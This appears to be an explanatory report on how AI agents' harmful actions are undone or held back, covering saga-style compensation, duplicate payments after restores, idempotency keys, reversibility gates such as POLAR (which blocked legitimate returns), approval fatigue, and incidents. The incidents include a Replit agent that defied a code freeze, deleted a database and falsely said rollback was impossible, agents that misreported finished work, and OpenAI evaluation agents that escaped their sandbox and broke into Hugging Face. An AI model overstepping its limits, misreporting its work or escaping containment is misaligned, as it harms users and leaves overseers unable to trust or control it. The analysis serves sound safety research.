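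For a harder test, the researchers added three tasks with failures that the instructions didn't mention. In the last one, the agent had to book flights for three people, and the third booking always failed, so the agent had to cancel the other two.

| Task | Plain agent | Agent told to recover | SagaLLM | RAC | RAC with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines fail temporarily | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
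| Machines fail permanently | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Third booking fails | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

RAC did best overall, but with only three attempts per task, this is weak evidence. It did worst on the task that most needed compensation, and did even worse there with a stronger model, which the researchers suspect made things up. When they removed SagaLLM's limits on the task with permanent failures, it made about 34,000 unnecessary compensations and used 5 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) before giving up.

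If RAC finds no compensating tool for an action, it treats the action as having no side effects. It was designed this way because raising an error for every action without an inverse would block harmless ones, such as printing a line of text. But no tool can unsend an email, so at the shop RAC would skip all 60 emails unless the developer or the language model had specified a corrective email as their compensation. RAC also reverses everything when a job fails, including steps that were correct and useful.

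Ding and colleagues found that only 27 of 435 works include any form of rollback, compared with 269 on retrieving stored information and 200 on writing it. None of the 435 reports how often recovery succeeded after an agent's stored state became corrupted, or what resources it required. The shortage is probably real, because most of the search rounds specifically looked for work on rollback and related controls.

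### When the way back is blocked

A compensating action can also fail. RAC's published algorithm stops the rollback at the first compensating action that fails and sends the user an error report. In the saga above, the shop would restore the record and then try to send the correction. If the mail server were down, the shop would never ask for the €45. Continuing past the failure would recover more, but a customer might then receive a demand for money without an explanation. For each pair of steps, somebody has to decide, preferably before an incident, whether the second should still run if the first fails.

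Even a correct restore can do damage if people have done legitimate work since the agent acted. Suppose the agent deletes a customer's record, and the next morning the customer tries to log in, finds no account, registers again, and places an order. If the shop then restores the old record, it has two accounts with the same email address, one containing the customer's history and the other the new order, and an employee has to merge them. Checking version numbers wouldn't reveal the conflict, because nobody has touched the old record since the agent deleted it.

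The same applies to people outside the shop who have acted on what the agent told them. If the email said that a customer could keep the money and throw the product away, the customer may have done so. Asking for the €45 back would then leave the customer with neither the product nor the money. The saga's compensating action is still possible, but writing off the loss would be fairer. Patil and colleagues note that feedback on an agent's actions often arrives late, and that other things may build on a mistake in the meantime. Cases like these become more likely the longer a mistake goes unnoticed.

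A restore can also give the agent a false picture of its own work. Cline lets users restore files and task history separately. If an agent fixes a fault and tests the fix, and the user then restores only the files, the history still contains a passed test for code that is no longer there. Wu and colleagues ran 347 tasks on each of their five systems and restored a randomly chosen snapshot after each run. They found contradictions of this kind in 489 of the 1,735 runs, all with Hermes or Cline. Restoring the files and history together would prevent the contradiction in the example, but in the researchers' tests Hermes undid only the latest turn of the conversation, whichever snapshot the user chose.

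### Paying twice after a restore

Restoring an agent can cause new harm if the restored state dates from before an action that has already taken effect. Wu and colleagues demonstrated this with payments in LangGraph, which saves its state only when a step is complete. Their test agent had approval to pay an invoice, and LangGraph saved this state. In the next step, the agent paid the invoice and then requested a receipt, but the receipt service, which the researchers assumed an attacker controlled, returned an error. The error kept the step from completing, so LangGraph did not save the payment. The agent went back to the saved state, in which the invoice was approved but unpaid, and paid it again.

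The approval was genuine and the restore worked as designed. An ordinary outage at the receipt service could have the same result.

Wu and colleagues found effects missing from the restored agent's records in only 40 of the 1,735 runs (2.3%). However, the tasks mostly involved local files, databases and simulated environments, so few could have produced a lasting outside effect. The researchers then built 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages, or created and changed resources, and interrupted each one between the action and the saving of the agent's progress. When the agent acted before saving, recovery failed in 90 workflows, typically because the restored agent repeated the action. When it saved before acting, recovery failed in 93, typically because the restored agent skipped an action that had never happened. Changing the order only replaced one type of error with another. The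 interruptions were deliberately timed for the worst possible moment, so these results don't estimate how often real agents repeat or skip actions.

Other agent frameworks have the same problem as LangGraph. *ACRFence* (2026) surveyed 12 and found none that ensures a tool call takes effect exactly once.

An agent can also repeat an action when nothing has been restored. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents in simulated business software, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed a $15.50 checkout and credited the customer with 155 loyalty points. When the simulated customer asked for details that the tools hadn't supplied, the agent wrongly said it had made up the transaction. It later ran the whole checkout again, which created a second transaction and added another 155 points. Automatic checks of its actions and replies found nothing wrong. Only a comparison with the final points balance revealed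 the duplicate.

### Idempotency keys and reconciliation

The standard protection against duplicates is an idempotency key, an identifier that the sender attaches to a request so the receiver can detect a repeat. If the payment company Stripe receives a second request with the same key and details, it returns the original result without charging again. If the details differ, Stripe rejects the request.

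This works only if the key stays the same, which is harder with agents than with conventional software. Wang and colleagues point out that the model generates a retried request anew, so its content may differ from the original. In an example from *ACRFence*, the restored agent attempts the same transfer under a new identifier, so a check for repeated identifiers doesn't detect the repeat. The shop's software should therefore create the key itself from something that doesn't change, such as the return number. The order number alone isn't enough, because a customer may return two items from one order on different days.

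In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) measured how much keys help. Li tested nine models on six simulated services, including billing, email and support tickets, and introduced faults such as missing replies. When a request had taken effect and only the reply was missing, the strongest models almost always checked before trying again, and duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs. When the request was still on its way, they checked, found nothing and sent it again, which caused duplicates in 56% of runs. When the network delivered one request twice, duplicates occurred in 74% of runs.

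Li also proves that checking alone can't solve the problem, for much the same reason that Zhu and Wang gave for stops. Until a delayed refund takes effect, every check returns the same result as if the request had been lost. Sending a new request in the meantime is right if the first was lost, but refunds the customer twice if the first was only delayed.

Waiting helps if the longest possible delay is short and known. When every late request took effect after 90 seconds, a two-minute wait gave the right result in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting a full hour gave the right result in only 84%. Under the same delays, using software that automatically attached a key to every request raised this to 94%, and the runs took 1.5 simulated minutes on average.

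Across the faults Li tested, offering a key for every action lowered the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. The models used keys in 98% of runs without extra instruction. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it for the second, for example by adding "-retry1". Both mistakes are reasons to let software set the key. But in the original version of the services, only two of the eleven actions that could create duplicates accepted a key, and Li thinks many real services do no better.

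When ordinary client software automatically retried failed requests without keys, before the model saw them, the share of runs in which everything happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. RAC's second step, which retries after temporary errors, carries the same risk for any tool that doesn't accept keys, because a refund that times out looks like a temporary error even if the customer has already received the money.

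Where keys are missing, the shop has to reconcile its records with the other party's by comparing them and resolving each difference. Before it restarts the returns agent, it can download the payment company's list of refunds since 14:40 and match it with its own database. A refund that appears only in the company's list needs an entry in the database. If a refund appears only in the database, it may never have gone out or may still be on its way, so the shop should check with the company before sending it again.

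An out-of-date list can be worse than none. In Li's tests, agents duplicated 31% of actions when the only available list was out of date, but 13% when there was no list, because they then usually asked a person. In the simulation, that person always knew the truth, which makes the 13% figure too optimistic.

The shop also can't rely on the agent's own report instead of comparing the records, because in 90% of Li's runs that produced a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed. Neither keys nor reconciliation would catch the returns agent's original mistake, since each of the 60 wrong refunds appears exactly once in both sets of records.

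## The case for holding back actions that cannot be undone

The returns agent's first wrong email reached a customer within seconds, before any employee could have cancelled the run, and no tool can take it back. When an action takes effect too quickly to stop and cannot be undone, any control has to come before it. Supporters of this view would let the agent freely read orders, check them against the returns policy and draft emails, and would intervene only when it tries to send an email or pay a refund. Whether this works depends on how well the shop can identify those actions and how much it loses by holding them.

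### Sorting actions by reversibility

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) sorts an agent's tools into five groups by what it takes to reverse their effects. The examples in the table are invented.

| What reverses the effect | Example at a shop |
|---|---|
| Another tool restores exactly what changed | Put an order on hold, then release it |
| The same tool does, while some condition holds | Change a delivery address, until the parcel leaves |
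| Another tool offsets the effect at a cost | Cancel a courier and pay the fee |
| Nothing, because the action used something up | Redeem a single-use voucher |
| Nothing, because the effect has left the system | Send an email |

Which row a call belongs in depends on what the system has saved, not just on the tool's name. Suppose the agent deletes the record of a customer who registered at 09:00. If the database keeps earlier versions, the shop can restore the record in a minute, until the system purges those versions. If the database keeps none and the last backup dates from 02:00, the same call deletes the record permanently.

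Programmers have the same problem with Git, a program that stores successive versions of code. Its hard reset command discards changes not yet saved as a version. The command is harmless when there are no such changes, but it can destroy a day's unsaved work. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the software that reviews the programming agent's commands now receives the project's current status before it approves or blocks a reset.

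### Ways to hold an action back

The strictest control is to deny the agent permission to take irreversible actions. A returns agent has to read customer records, but it has no obvious need to delete them. If its credential hadn't allowed deletion, the 1,200 records would have survived the agent's misreading. Some jobs do include a destructive step. Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC told IT Brew that the agent should hand that work to a script that follows known steps and can write an "undo file" describing the original state.

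Spending and rate limits don't require judging individual actions. The shop's €500 daily cap would have let 11 refunds through and held the other 49, but it would also hold correct refunds on a busy day.

In a dry run, the software lists what a command would do without running it. This helps because the effects of a command are often unclear from its text. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 analysis of 290 reports of agents damaging files, counts 31 in which users approved an action they couldn't properly judge because the prompt showed the command but not its effect on their files.

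Staging goes further and lets the agent finish its work on a copy. In Chen, Dong and colleagues' *Cordon* (2026), file changes go into a shadow copy that the agent can read back, so it continues as though they were real. Emails, payments and other outside actions wait in an outbox. The software then checks the whole task, and either applies the changes and releases the outbox or discards everything. Staging works less well when a later step needs the result of an outside action. For example, a payment waiting in the outbox returns no reference number for the agent to use.

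A plain delay is simpler. If every refund waits in a queue before it goes out, and cancelling the run also empties the queue, the formula for a steady rate of harm becomes

loss = rate × (time to stop − delay),

or zero if the delay is longer. With a hold of 4 minutes, the shop would have lost 36 refunds, worth €1,620, instead of 60. With a hold of 15 minutes it would have lost none, because the employee cancelled the run after 10. The delay gives a late stop the power to prevent effects that it would otherwise leave in place, at the price of making every customer wait a quarter of an hour.

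Human approval is the most common control and the most disputed. Unlike a delay, it prevents an action from going ahead when nobody is paying attention.

### The output-commit rule

Fault-tolerance researchers met this problem long before agents existed. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) describes systems that save their state at intervals and return to a saved state after a crash. Returning to that state can't undo what the system has already done in the outside world. If a cash machine pays out €100, crashes and restarts from a state saved before the withdrawal, the customer has the money and the bank has no record of it.

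A system must therefore make sure, before it sends anything out, that it can recover the state from which it sends, so that it never needs to roll back past an output it has already released. This is called the output-commit problem. Each output has to wait while the system secures its records. The double payment in LangGraph broke this rule because the agent paid the invoice before the framework had saved that step. *ACRFence* also connects agents to the older research.

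The classical rule protects against crashes, but the returns agent never crashed. It could have saved every step before each refund and still sent out 60 wrong ones. Saving the agent's state does not prevent errors in its reasoning, which may also require a shop to roll back.

Chen and colleagues add the missing condition. Cordon may commit a task only if

valid(task) and staged(outside effects) and recoverable(local changes).

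A task is valid if it fits what the user currently wants, what the agent currently has authority to do, and the operator's policy. The hard part is then checking validity. If a second language model reads the recall clause the way the first one did, it will approve all 60 refunds. A fixed rule that compares each product with the list of recalled products would stop them, but someone has to think to write it.

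### POLAR: no recovery path, no action

Before the agent makes each call, POLAR looks for a way to reverse its effects, and blocks the call if it finds none that is good enough.

1. Before the agent runs, a person writes down which tools reverse which, what is lost in the process, and how confident they are in each entry.
2. When the agent proposes a call that would change something, POLAR takes the current state from the database and the record of earlier calls. It doesn't rely on the model's account of them.
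3. It searches the entries for a sequence of actions that would reverse the proposed one, and checks any conditions against the current state.
4. It scores each action in that sequence. An exact inverse scores the person's confidence, w. A compensating action scores w × (1 − loss). If the proposed action is irreversible, the score is 0.
5. The whole sequence gets the score of its weakest action. Below 0.80, or without a complete sequence, POLAR blocks the call and records the reason.

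Suppose the entry for cancelling a courier has a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.10. It scores 0.95 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.855, and POLAR lets the agent book the courier. With a loss of 0.20, the score would be 0.76 and POLAR would block the booking. The calculation doesn't require a language model, so anyone can trace a refusal to a particular entry. But the tested version did not carry out the recovery sequence or simulate the state after the action, so a sequence that looks sound might still fail.

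Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on τ²-bench, in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company. Six models each attempted 50 tasks three times in every setting. The table shows the average reward, from 0 to 1, without POLAR and then with it.

| Model | Airline | Shop | Phone company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.35 → 0.46 | 0.21 → 0.11 | 0.03 → 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 → 0.47 | 0.05 → 0.08 | 0.01 → 0.06 |
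| Nemotron 9B | 0.28 → 0.39 | 0.17 → 0.14 | 0.13 → 0.08 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | 0.37 → 0.48 | 0.10 → 0.08 | 0.01 → 0.01 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.53 → 0.45 | 0.46 → 0.21 | 0.09 → 0.11 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.66 → 0.54 | 0.38 → 0.17 | 0.33 → 0.27 |

POLAR raised rewards in 8 of the 18 combinations. On the airline tasks, it also did better with all six models than a gate in which a language model judged each call. But the two strongest agents earned lower rewards with POLAR on the airline tasks and lost more than half their reward on the shop tasks. All six models are far weaker than the leading ones of late 2026, so the results are weak evidence of how POLAR would affect those.

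The losses at the shop probably occurred because POLAR treats returns and exchanges of delivered goods as effects that leave the system, and so blocked them. With gpt-oss-120B, it blocked returns 150 times, although customers are entitled to ask for them. This gate would have stopped a returns agent from making the 60 wrong refunds, but also from making any correct ones.

Another test also casts doubt on the gains. The researchers removed every entry except exact inverses, and since no airline tool has one, POLAR then refused almost every change. Qwen3-8B's reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version in the same test series. The search for a recovery path may therefore have helped only by making the agent more cautious. The reward also does not measure prevented harm, because nobody labelled the 1,745 blocked calls as harmful or harmless. POLAR can ask the user for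 consent instead of refusing, which would suit a shop better, but Kang and colleagues withheld their comparison for that setting because their records were inconsistent.

### How many actions are irreversible

If most of what agents do were irreversible, holding it all back would leave little point in using them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the best available figure. Anthropic had Claude classify, in context, a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents had made through its public interface. Only 0.8% of the calls, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

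The sample covers one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026. Software engineering accounted for nearly half the calls, and agents that make many small edits count for more than agents that do a job in a few steps. Claude's judgement could be wrong, and privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data. They also couldn't tell real actions from tests or see what a customer's own systems did afterwards, so a deletion that looked reversible may have had no backup.

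Approving only irreversible calls saves a lot of time on average, but the share of calls that are irreversible varies widely between agents. At the average rate, 8 of every 1,000 calls are irreversible. At 2 minutes per check, approving all 1,000 takes 33 hours, and approving only those 8 takes 16 minutes. If the returns agent makes six calls for each return, and two of them are the refund and the email, a third of its calls are irreversible. Checking the shop's refunds in advance takes just as long, however rarely programming agents take irreversible actions.

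The share also does not measure potential damage, since a single call can delete a database. Anthropic itself warns that averages can hide the riskiest uses.

Anthropic also advises against rules that would require people to approve every action, which it expects would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. In its data, experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. That is a reasonable way to supervise code that can be tested and changed, but interrupting the agent doesn't help once a customer has received its email.

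### Approval fatigue

People who answer many prompts stop reading them. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

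Anthropic published these numbers to explain why it was making that classifier the default, and the testers had no projects of their own at risk. In other research, people were more careful but still unreliable. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who approved actions as they came up let through 40% of those that went beyond what the agent should have done. Other participants wrote rules in advance. In the initial sample, which had only 16 people in this group, their rules and approvals together blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case approval.

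The usual reply is that agents should ask for approval less often and show more when they do. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some may prefer another approach, but they are evidently reading the plans. Yet *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that the typical approval prompt shows a raw command on a single line. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts should show whether the user could recover from the action. It also warns against treating repeated approval as a standing preference, because users may be approving out of habit or to meet a deadline.

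### Delay and wrong classifications

Holding actions for approval makes tasks take longer. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the average task took 25.6 seconds without Cordon and 31.4 seconds when somebody approved every held action. The delay could be longer in a real shop, where the employee who approves actions may be away.

Delaying an action also creates a new risk that it will run after its approval has been withdrawn. Suppose an employee approves 30 refunds at 14:45, a colleague notices the recall clause at 14:50 and withdraws the approval, and the queue releases the refunds at 15:00. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) reports that two agent toolkits, LangChain and the OpenHands SDK, carry out approved calls without rechecking the approval. In its tests, a publishing step that checked only the target resource applied all 12 changes whose approval the researchers had revoked.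 The paper's remedy is to check authority when the effect becomes final, and any refund queue would need to do the same.

Selective approval also fails if the software sorts actions wrongly. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of Claude Code's classifier, which looks for dangerous actions the user hasn't authorised, let through 17% of 52 real examples of such actions and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly counted something the user had said as authorisation, such as treating "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite its history.

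When irreversible actions are rare, even a low error rate can produce more false alarms than real cases. If 8 calls in 1,000 are irreversible and a classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it produces about 10 false alarms. Most approval prompts then concern harmless actions, and the people reviewing them become fatigued again.

A designer must also choose what happens to an action that nobody has classified. RAC assumes that an action without a known inverse has no side effects, while POLAR blocks it. For a shop, sending unclassified actions to a person seems the better default, provided that somebody then classifies them so staff don't face the same question every day.

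### Harm from permitted steps

A check on single actions can pass every step of a harmful sequence, such as a series of €45 refunds that each look ordinary. Chen and colleagues built 45 tasks around this kind of harm. In one, an agent reads a log containing a password, summarises it and posts the summary to a chat. The existing kinds of defence they adapted for the test prevented the harm in 14 tasks, detected it too late in 5 and missed it in 26. Cordon prevented it in all 45 because it examined the pending effects together with the steps that had led to them.

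The researchers designed both the tasks and the rules, so a perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems. Still, one of the tasks, a mass deletion, shows why the approach works. The command stayed inside a folder that the agent was allowed to change, so a check on location allowed it. Because the deletions were staged, Cordon could count them, and it discarded them when the count exceeded its threshold. On samples of two standard tests with harmless tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it.

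A person who approves actions needs the same overview. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) presents an approval screen that links a request to the agent's earlier steps and shows their combined effect. For the shop, the screen could show "refund number 31 in five minutes, €1,395 so far" instead of "refund €45?".

### The returns agent under these controls

| Effect | Can the shop reverse it alone? | Control that would have held it back |
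|---|---|---|
| 60 refunds | No, once the money arrives | A 15-minute delay, or approval of the batch |
| 60 emails | No | An outbox that releases each email after its refund |
| 1,200 deleted records | Only with versions or a recent backup | No permission to delete, or a threshold on deletions |
| Hourly job | Yes | No permission to create jobs |
| Orders handed to a second agent | Partly | No permission to delegate |

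Sorting actions by reversibility would have caught the refunds and emails, and the deletions if the database kept no earlier versions. It would have allowed the hourly job, along with the wrong refunds that job issued, because an employee can delete a job in seconds. Claude Code's classifier considers more than reversibility, and its default rules also block scheduled jobs that would keep running after the session.

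The job and the second agent matter less if the shop puts the delay on the payment tool itself, because every refund then waits in the same queue.

Whether an employee caught the mistake would have depended on how the agent asked for approval. Sixty separate prompts, at 2 minutes each, would have taken two hours to review, and each request would have looked normal. If the agent had instead sent a single request to refund 60 orders under the recall clause, with the products listed, anyone who knew that the shop had recalled only one of those products would have seen the mistake. An employee who had never heard of the recall might still have approved the whole batch.

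## What was recovered and what was lost in incidents of 2025 and 2026

In the two best-known cases of an agent deleting a company's database, the data was recovered. Both times the owner first believed it was gone, because neither he nor the agent knew that a copy existed. In other incidents, a hobby developer recovered only part of a database, and the AI platform Hugging Face can't make private files secret again after OpenAI's agents copied them in July 2026.

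### Replit: the rollback that the agent called impossible

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software on request. After nine days of work, the agent deleted the app's live database. According to SaaStr, the database held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

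Lemkin had announced a freeze on all changes and warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. But the freeze was only text in a conversation, and Replit offered no way to enforce one. The app also used a single database for both testing and real use, so the agent tested things on live data. When its queries returned nothing, it ran commands that destroyed the data.

The agent then told Lemkin that Replit's rollback didn't cover databases and that it had destroyed every version. Both statements were wrong. Lemkin wrote that "the rollback did work" in a post that LatestLY reproduces. The post is dated 18 July, the same day as his first report of the deletion.

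Accounts differ slightly on how Lemkin got the data back. Replit's spokesperson told IT Brew that checkpoints, the saved versions of a project, reversed the deletion. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data "manually". Both accounts can be true if he started the rollback himself after the agent had told him it wouldn't work.

The correct answer was in Replit's own quick-start guide, quoted by The Stack, which says that a rollback also reverts database changes. TechTarget reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, explained that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". Replit has since made the agent search those docs.

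A false statement like this can turn a recoverable loss into a permanent one. Replit's rollback discards everything that happened after the checkpoint. If Lemkin had believed the agent and spent a week collecting the records again, a later rollback would have erased that week's work. The agent also exaggerated the damage, telling Lemkin it had destroyed "months of work in seconds" on a project nine days old. Lemkin told Fortune that, knowing what he knows now, he would have challenged the agent and found out it was wrong.

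The Stack doubts that the app counted as a "production" app, calling it a pet project, and notes that Lemkin never published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. These are fair objections to treating the case as a business disaster, but Lemkin and Replit agree that the rollback worked. Replit then separated test databases from live ones and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. SaaStr welcomed both changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

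### PocketOS: nine seconds to delete, more than 30 hours to recover

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. The founder, Jer Crane, described what happened next in a post on X the following day.

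According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent ran into a credential that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a block of storage, at the hosting company Railway. It used a token from an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it also permitted deletions. The volume held the live database. The database was gone after nine seconds, and its backups, which Railway kept in the same volume, seemed to be gone too.

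Within ten minutes Crane had contacted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. In the meantime Crane restored the newest backup he could find, which was three months old.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment histories at Stripe, calendar entries and confirmation emails. The old backup also created a mismatch for reconciliation to resolve. Rental companies that had signed up in the previous three months were missing from PocketOS's database, but Stripe was still billing them. Crane expected the clean-up to take weeks.

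On Sunday he reported that Railway had recovered the data. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) quotes him as saying that once Cooper found out, he "got our data restored within 30 minutes". Cooper confirmed this to ABC News. Railway published an explanation on the Tuesday. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the customer is running again "with all their data". The later statements contradict the first post on several points.

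| Point | Crane on Saturday | Later statements |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Three months of bookings and sign-ups lost | All recovered, according to Crane and Railway |
| Backups | Deleted with the volume | Only looked unavailable, and Railway also had off-site copies |
| Tokens | Railway offered none with narrower rights | Narrower ones existed, but the set-up page didn't make the choice obvious |
| Railway's response | No clear answer after 30 hours | Data restored within 30 minutes of Cooper's contact with Crane |

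Crane's post was accurate about what he could see on Saturday, but that didn't include Railway's off-site copies. The 30 minutes are counted from when Cooper stepped in, so they leave out most of the wait. Somebody may still have had to add any bookings that the rental companies entered into the three-month-old copy on Saturday.

Abdelwahab doesn't say which backup Railway used to recover the data. He mentions what Railway calls disaster backups, which it keeps for every customer in case a data centre fails, but he also writes that the deletion only made the ordinary backups look unavailable. The difference matters to other customers because they can check whether an ordinary backup exists, but can't plan around a copy they know nothing about.

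Requests from two other Railway customers suggest that the rescue was not a standard service. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a customer asked about a volume that had disappeared on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS lost its volume. A Railway employee answered that deletion through the same interface was immediate and permanent. If Railway keeps disaster backups for everyone, it may have had a copy of that volume too. Crane's post, which drew more than 6.8 million views, may have prompted a search that an ordinary request did not, although nothing in the public record proves this.

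The other customer had accidentally run a command that deleted data inside a running database, and asked for the same help as PocketOS. The reply in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* calls the cases "two very different scenarios". Railway guards against the loss of a whole volume, but a command inside the database leaves the volume in place. The returns agent also deleted its 1,200 customer records with commands inside the database, so the shop could expect the same answer.

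Railway has since fixed the problem that made the deletion so hard to reverse. Customers who deleted a volume in the dashboard already had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the programming interface took effect immediately. Both now take effect after 48 hours, and the backups are kept for that time too. If this delay had been in place in April, Crane could have undone the deletion himself on Friday afternoon.

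### A partly restored database and a lost television season

An agent can also report its own mistake promptly and still leave damage that nobody can fully repair. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. It's my fault"), retells a developer's Reddit post from July 2026. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 to the live database of a personal website, hosted at Supabase, and let it run commands without approval. The agent started a database tool that needs a scratch database, and gave it the live one. The tool empties its scratch database before rebuilding the tables, so it emptied the live database.

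The reset affected all 22 tables. It deleted nearly 130 entries about software tools, the settings for 21 comparison pages, and the user accounts, reviews and likes. The tool then rebuilt the tables from an outdated description that lacked the ones for blog posts and access keys, so those two vanished entirely. All this took about ten minutes. The agent went from sending routine progress reports to saying it had to stop and check for damage, and then admitted that it had destroyed the database.

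The developer recovered much of the content from backups and copies of the data elsewhere, but still had to rebuild parts of the site and refill the database. Antipov doesn't list what stayed missing. Because the site was a personal project, the main harm was probably the time spent rebuilding it. Missing accounts would have been more serious for a company with paying users.

In October 2026 an agent with access to the production server reportedly deleted the finished second season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*, which would be a much more expensive loss. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* relayed the account from the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, which attributed it to its sources. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) already described the agent's role as disputed, and cited Aftonbladet's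 figure of hundreds of lost working days.

The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed human error. It found no AI involvement, according to Priestley (2026) in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*. TV4 has an interest in how the story looks, but it had little to gain by blaming people instead of software. The claim about an agent also came from unnamed sources. On this evidence, the case doesn't belong in a list of agent incidents.

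It does show how people can redo lost work from material that the deletion didn't reach, which also helped PocketOS and the Supabase developer. The backup of the edited season had failed, but the raw footage survived, so the editors cut the show again. The premiere moved from November 2026 into 2027. Crane's customers similarly rebuilt their bookings from emails and payment records.

### When the effect is money

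The outcomes of agents' mistakes with money are harder to trace, because most of these mistakes are known only from users' complaints. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), a study by the data security company Cyera, describes one. A user asked Claude Code to close one position on the cryptocurrency exchange Bitget. The agent wrote and ran code that moved about 1,446 USDT, a digital currency that tracks the US dollar, from the user's ordinary wallet to the futures trading wallet. That was nearly the whole balance, and the user hadn't asked for a transfer.

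Unlike the shop with its refunds, the user could probably have moved the money back without anyone else's consent, because both wallets belonged to the user. But a balance in a futures wallet can serve as security for futures, which are bets on price movements, often made with borrowed money. If those bets had lost money before the user noticed the mistake, the exchange could have taken part of the balance to cover the losses. Cyera's study doesn't report whether the user got the money back into the first wallet.

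Unintended bills are more common among the cases with a stated amount. In one, a coding agent kept retrying a failed step and spent $4,200 in three hours, with nothing in place to stop it. At that rate, a spending limit or an alarm that ended the run after 15 minutes would have kept the bill to about $350. In another, an agent stuck in a loop made 2.3 million calls to an outside service over a weekend and ran up a $47,000 bill. A provider may waive such a bill, but the computing has already happened and the operator cannot reverse the charge alone.

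### OpenAI and Hugging Face: three weeks of warnings and repairs

The deletions at Replit and PocketOS were discovered within minutes or hours. When OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI didn't know for a week. The agents were being tested on their hacking skills in an environment that should have cut them off from the internet. OpenAI has published a detailed chronology.

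| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring alert leads to an evaluation run, which on-call staff decide not to stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes a compromised internal service offline |
| 7 July | The evaluations resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents intrude into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, without knowing its source |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to suspicious activity in its own systems |
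| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to Hugging Face and begins containment |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down a remaining version of the models involved |

On 5 July, responders took the service offline, kept its storage for investigation, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the access route they had found. But the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't realized that agents in different runs were exchanging messages through the service. The evaluations were running again on 7 July, and by 8 July agents had found another way onto the internet.

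The alert on 19 July came eight days after the intrusion began and six days after it ended. By then, stopping the agents at OpenAI could not have prevented anything at Hugging Face. The alert concerned different activity, against OpenAI's own infrastructure, and at first nothing connected it to the intrusion. On 17 July OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. The two investigations came together on 20 July, when OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside OpenAI. Hugging Face recognised two of the credentials as ones it had already replaced.

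Hugging Face had been repairing its systems without knowing whose agents had broken in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company closed the weakness behind the intrusion, removed the intruder's access, rebuilt the affected machines, and revoked and replaced the stolen credentials. The company also began replacing other credentials as a precaution, which makes sense when it is unclear which ones an intruder has read. It found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets its users download.

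Hugging Face had to find out what had happened before it could decide what to repair. Its log of the intrusion contained more than 17,000 events, some of them decoys. Language models helped it reconstruct the sequence in hours instead of the days this would normally have taken. Safety filters on the commercial models it tried first blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish a log of an attack from an attack, so it ran an open-weight model on its own machines.

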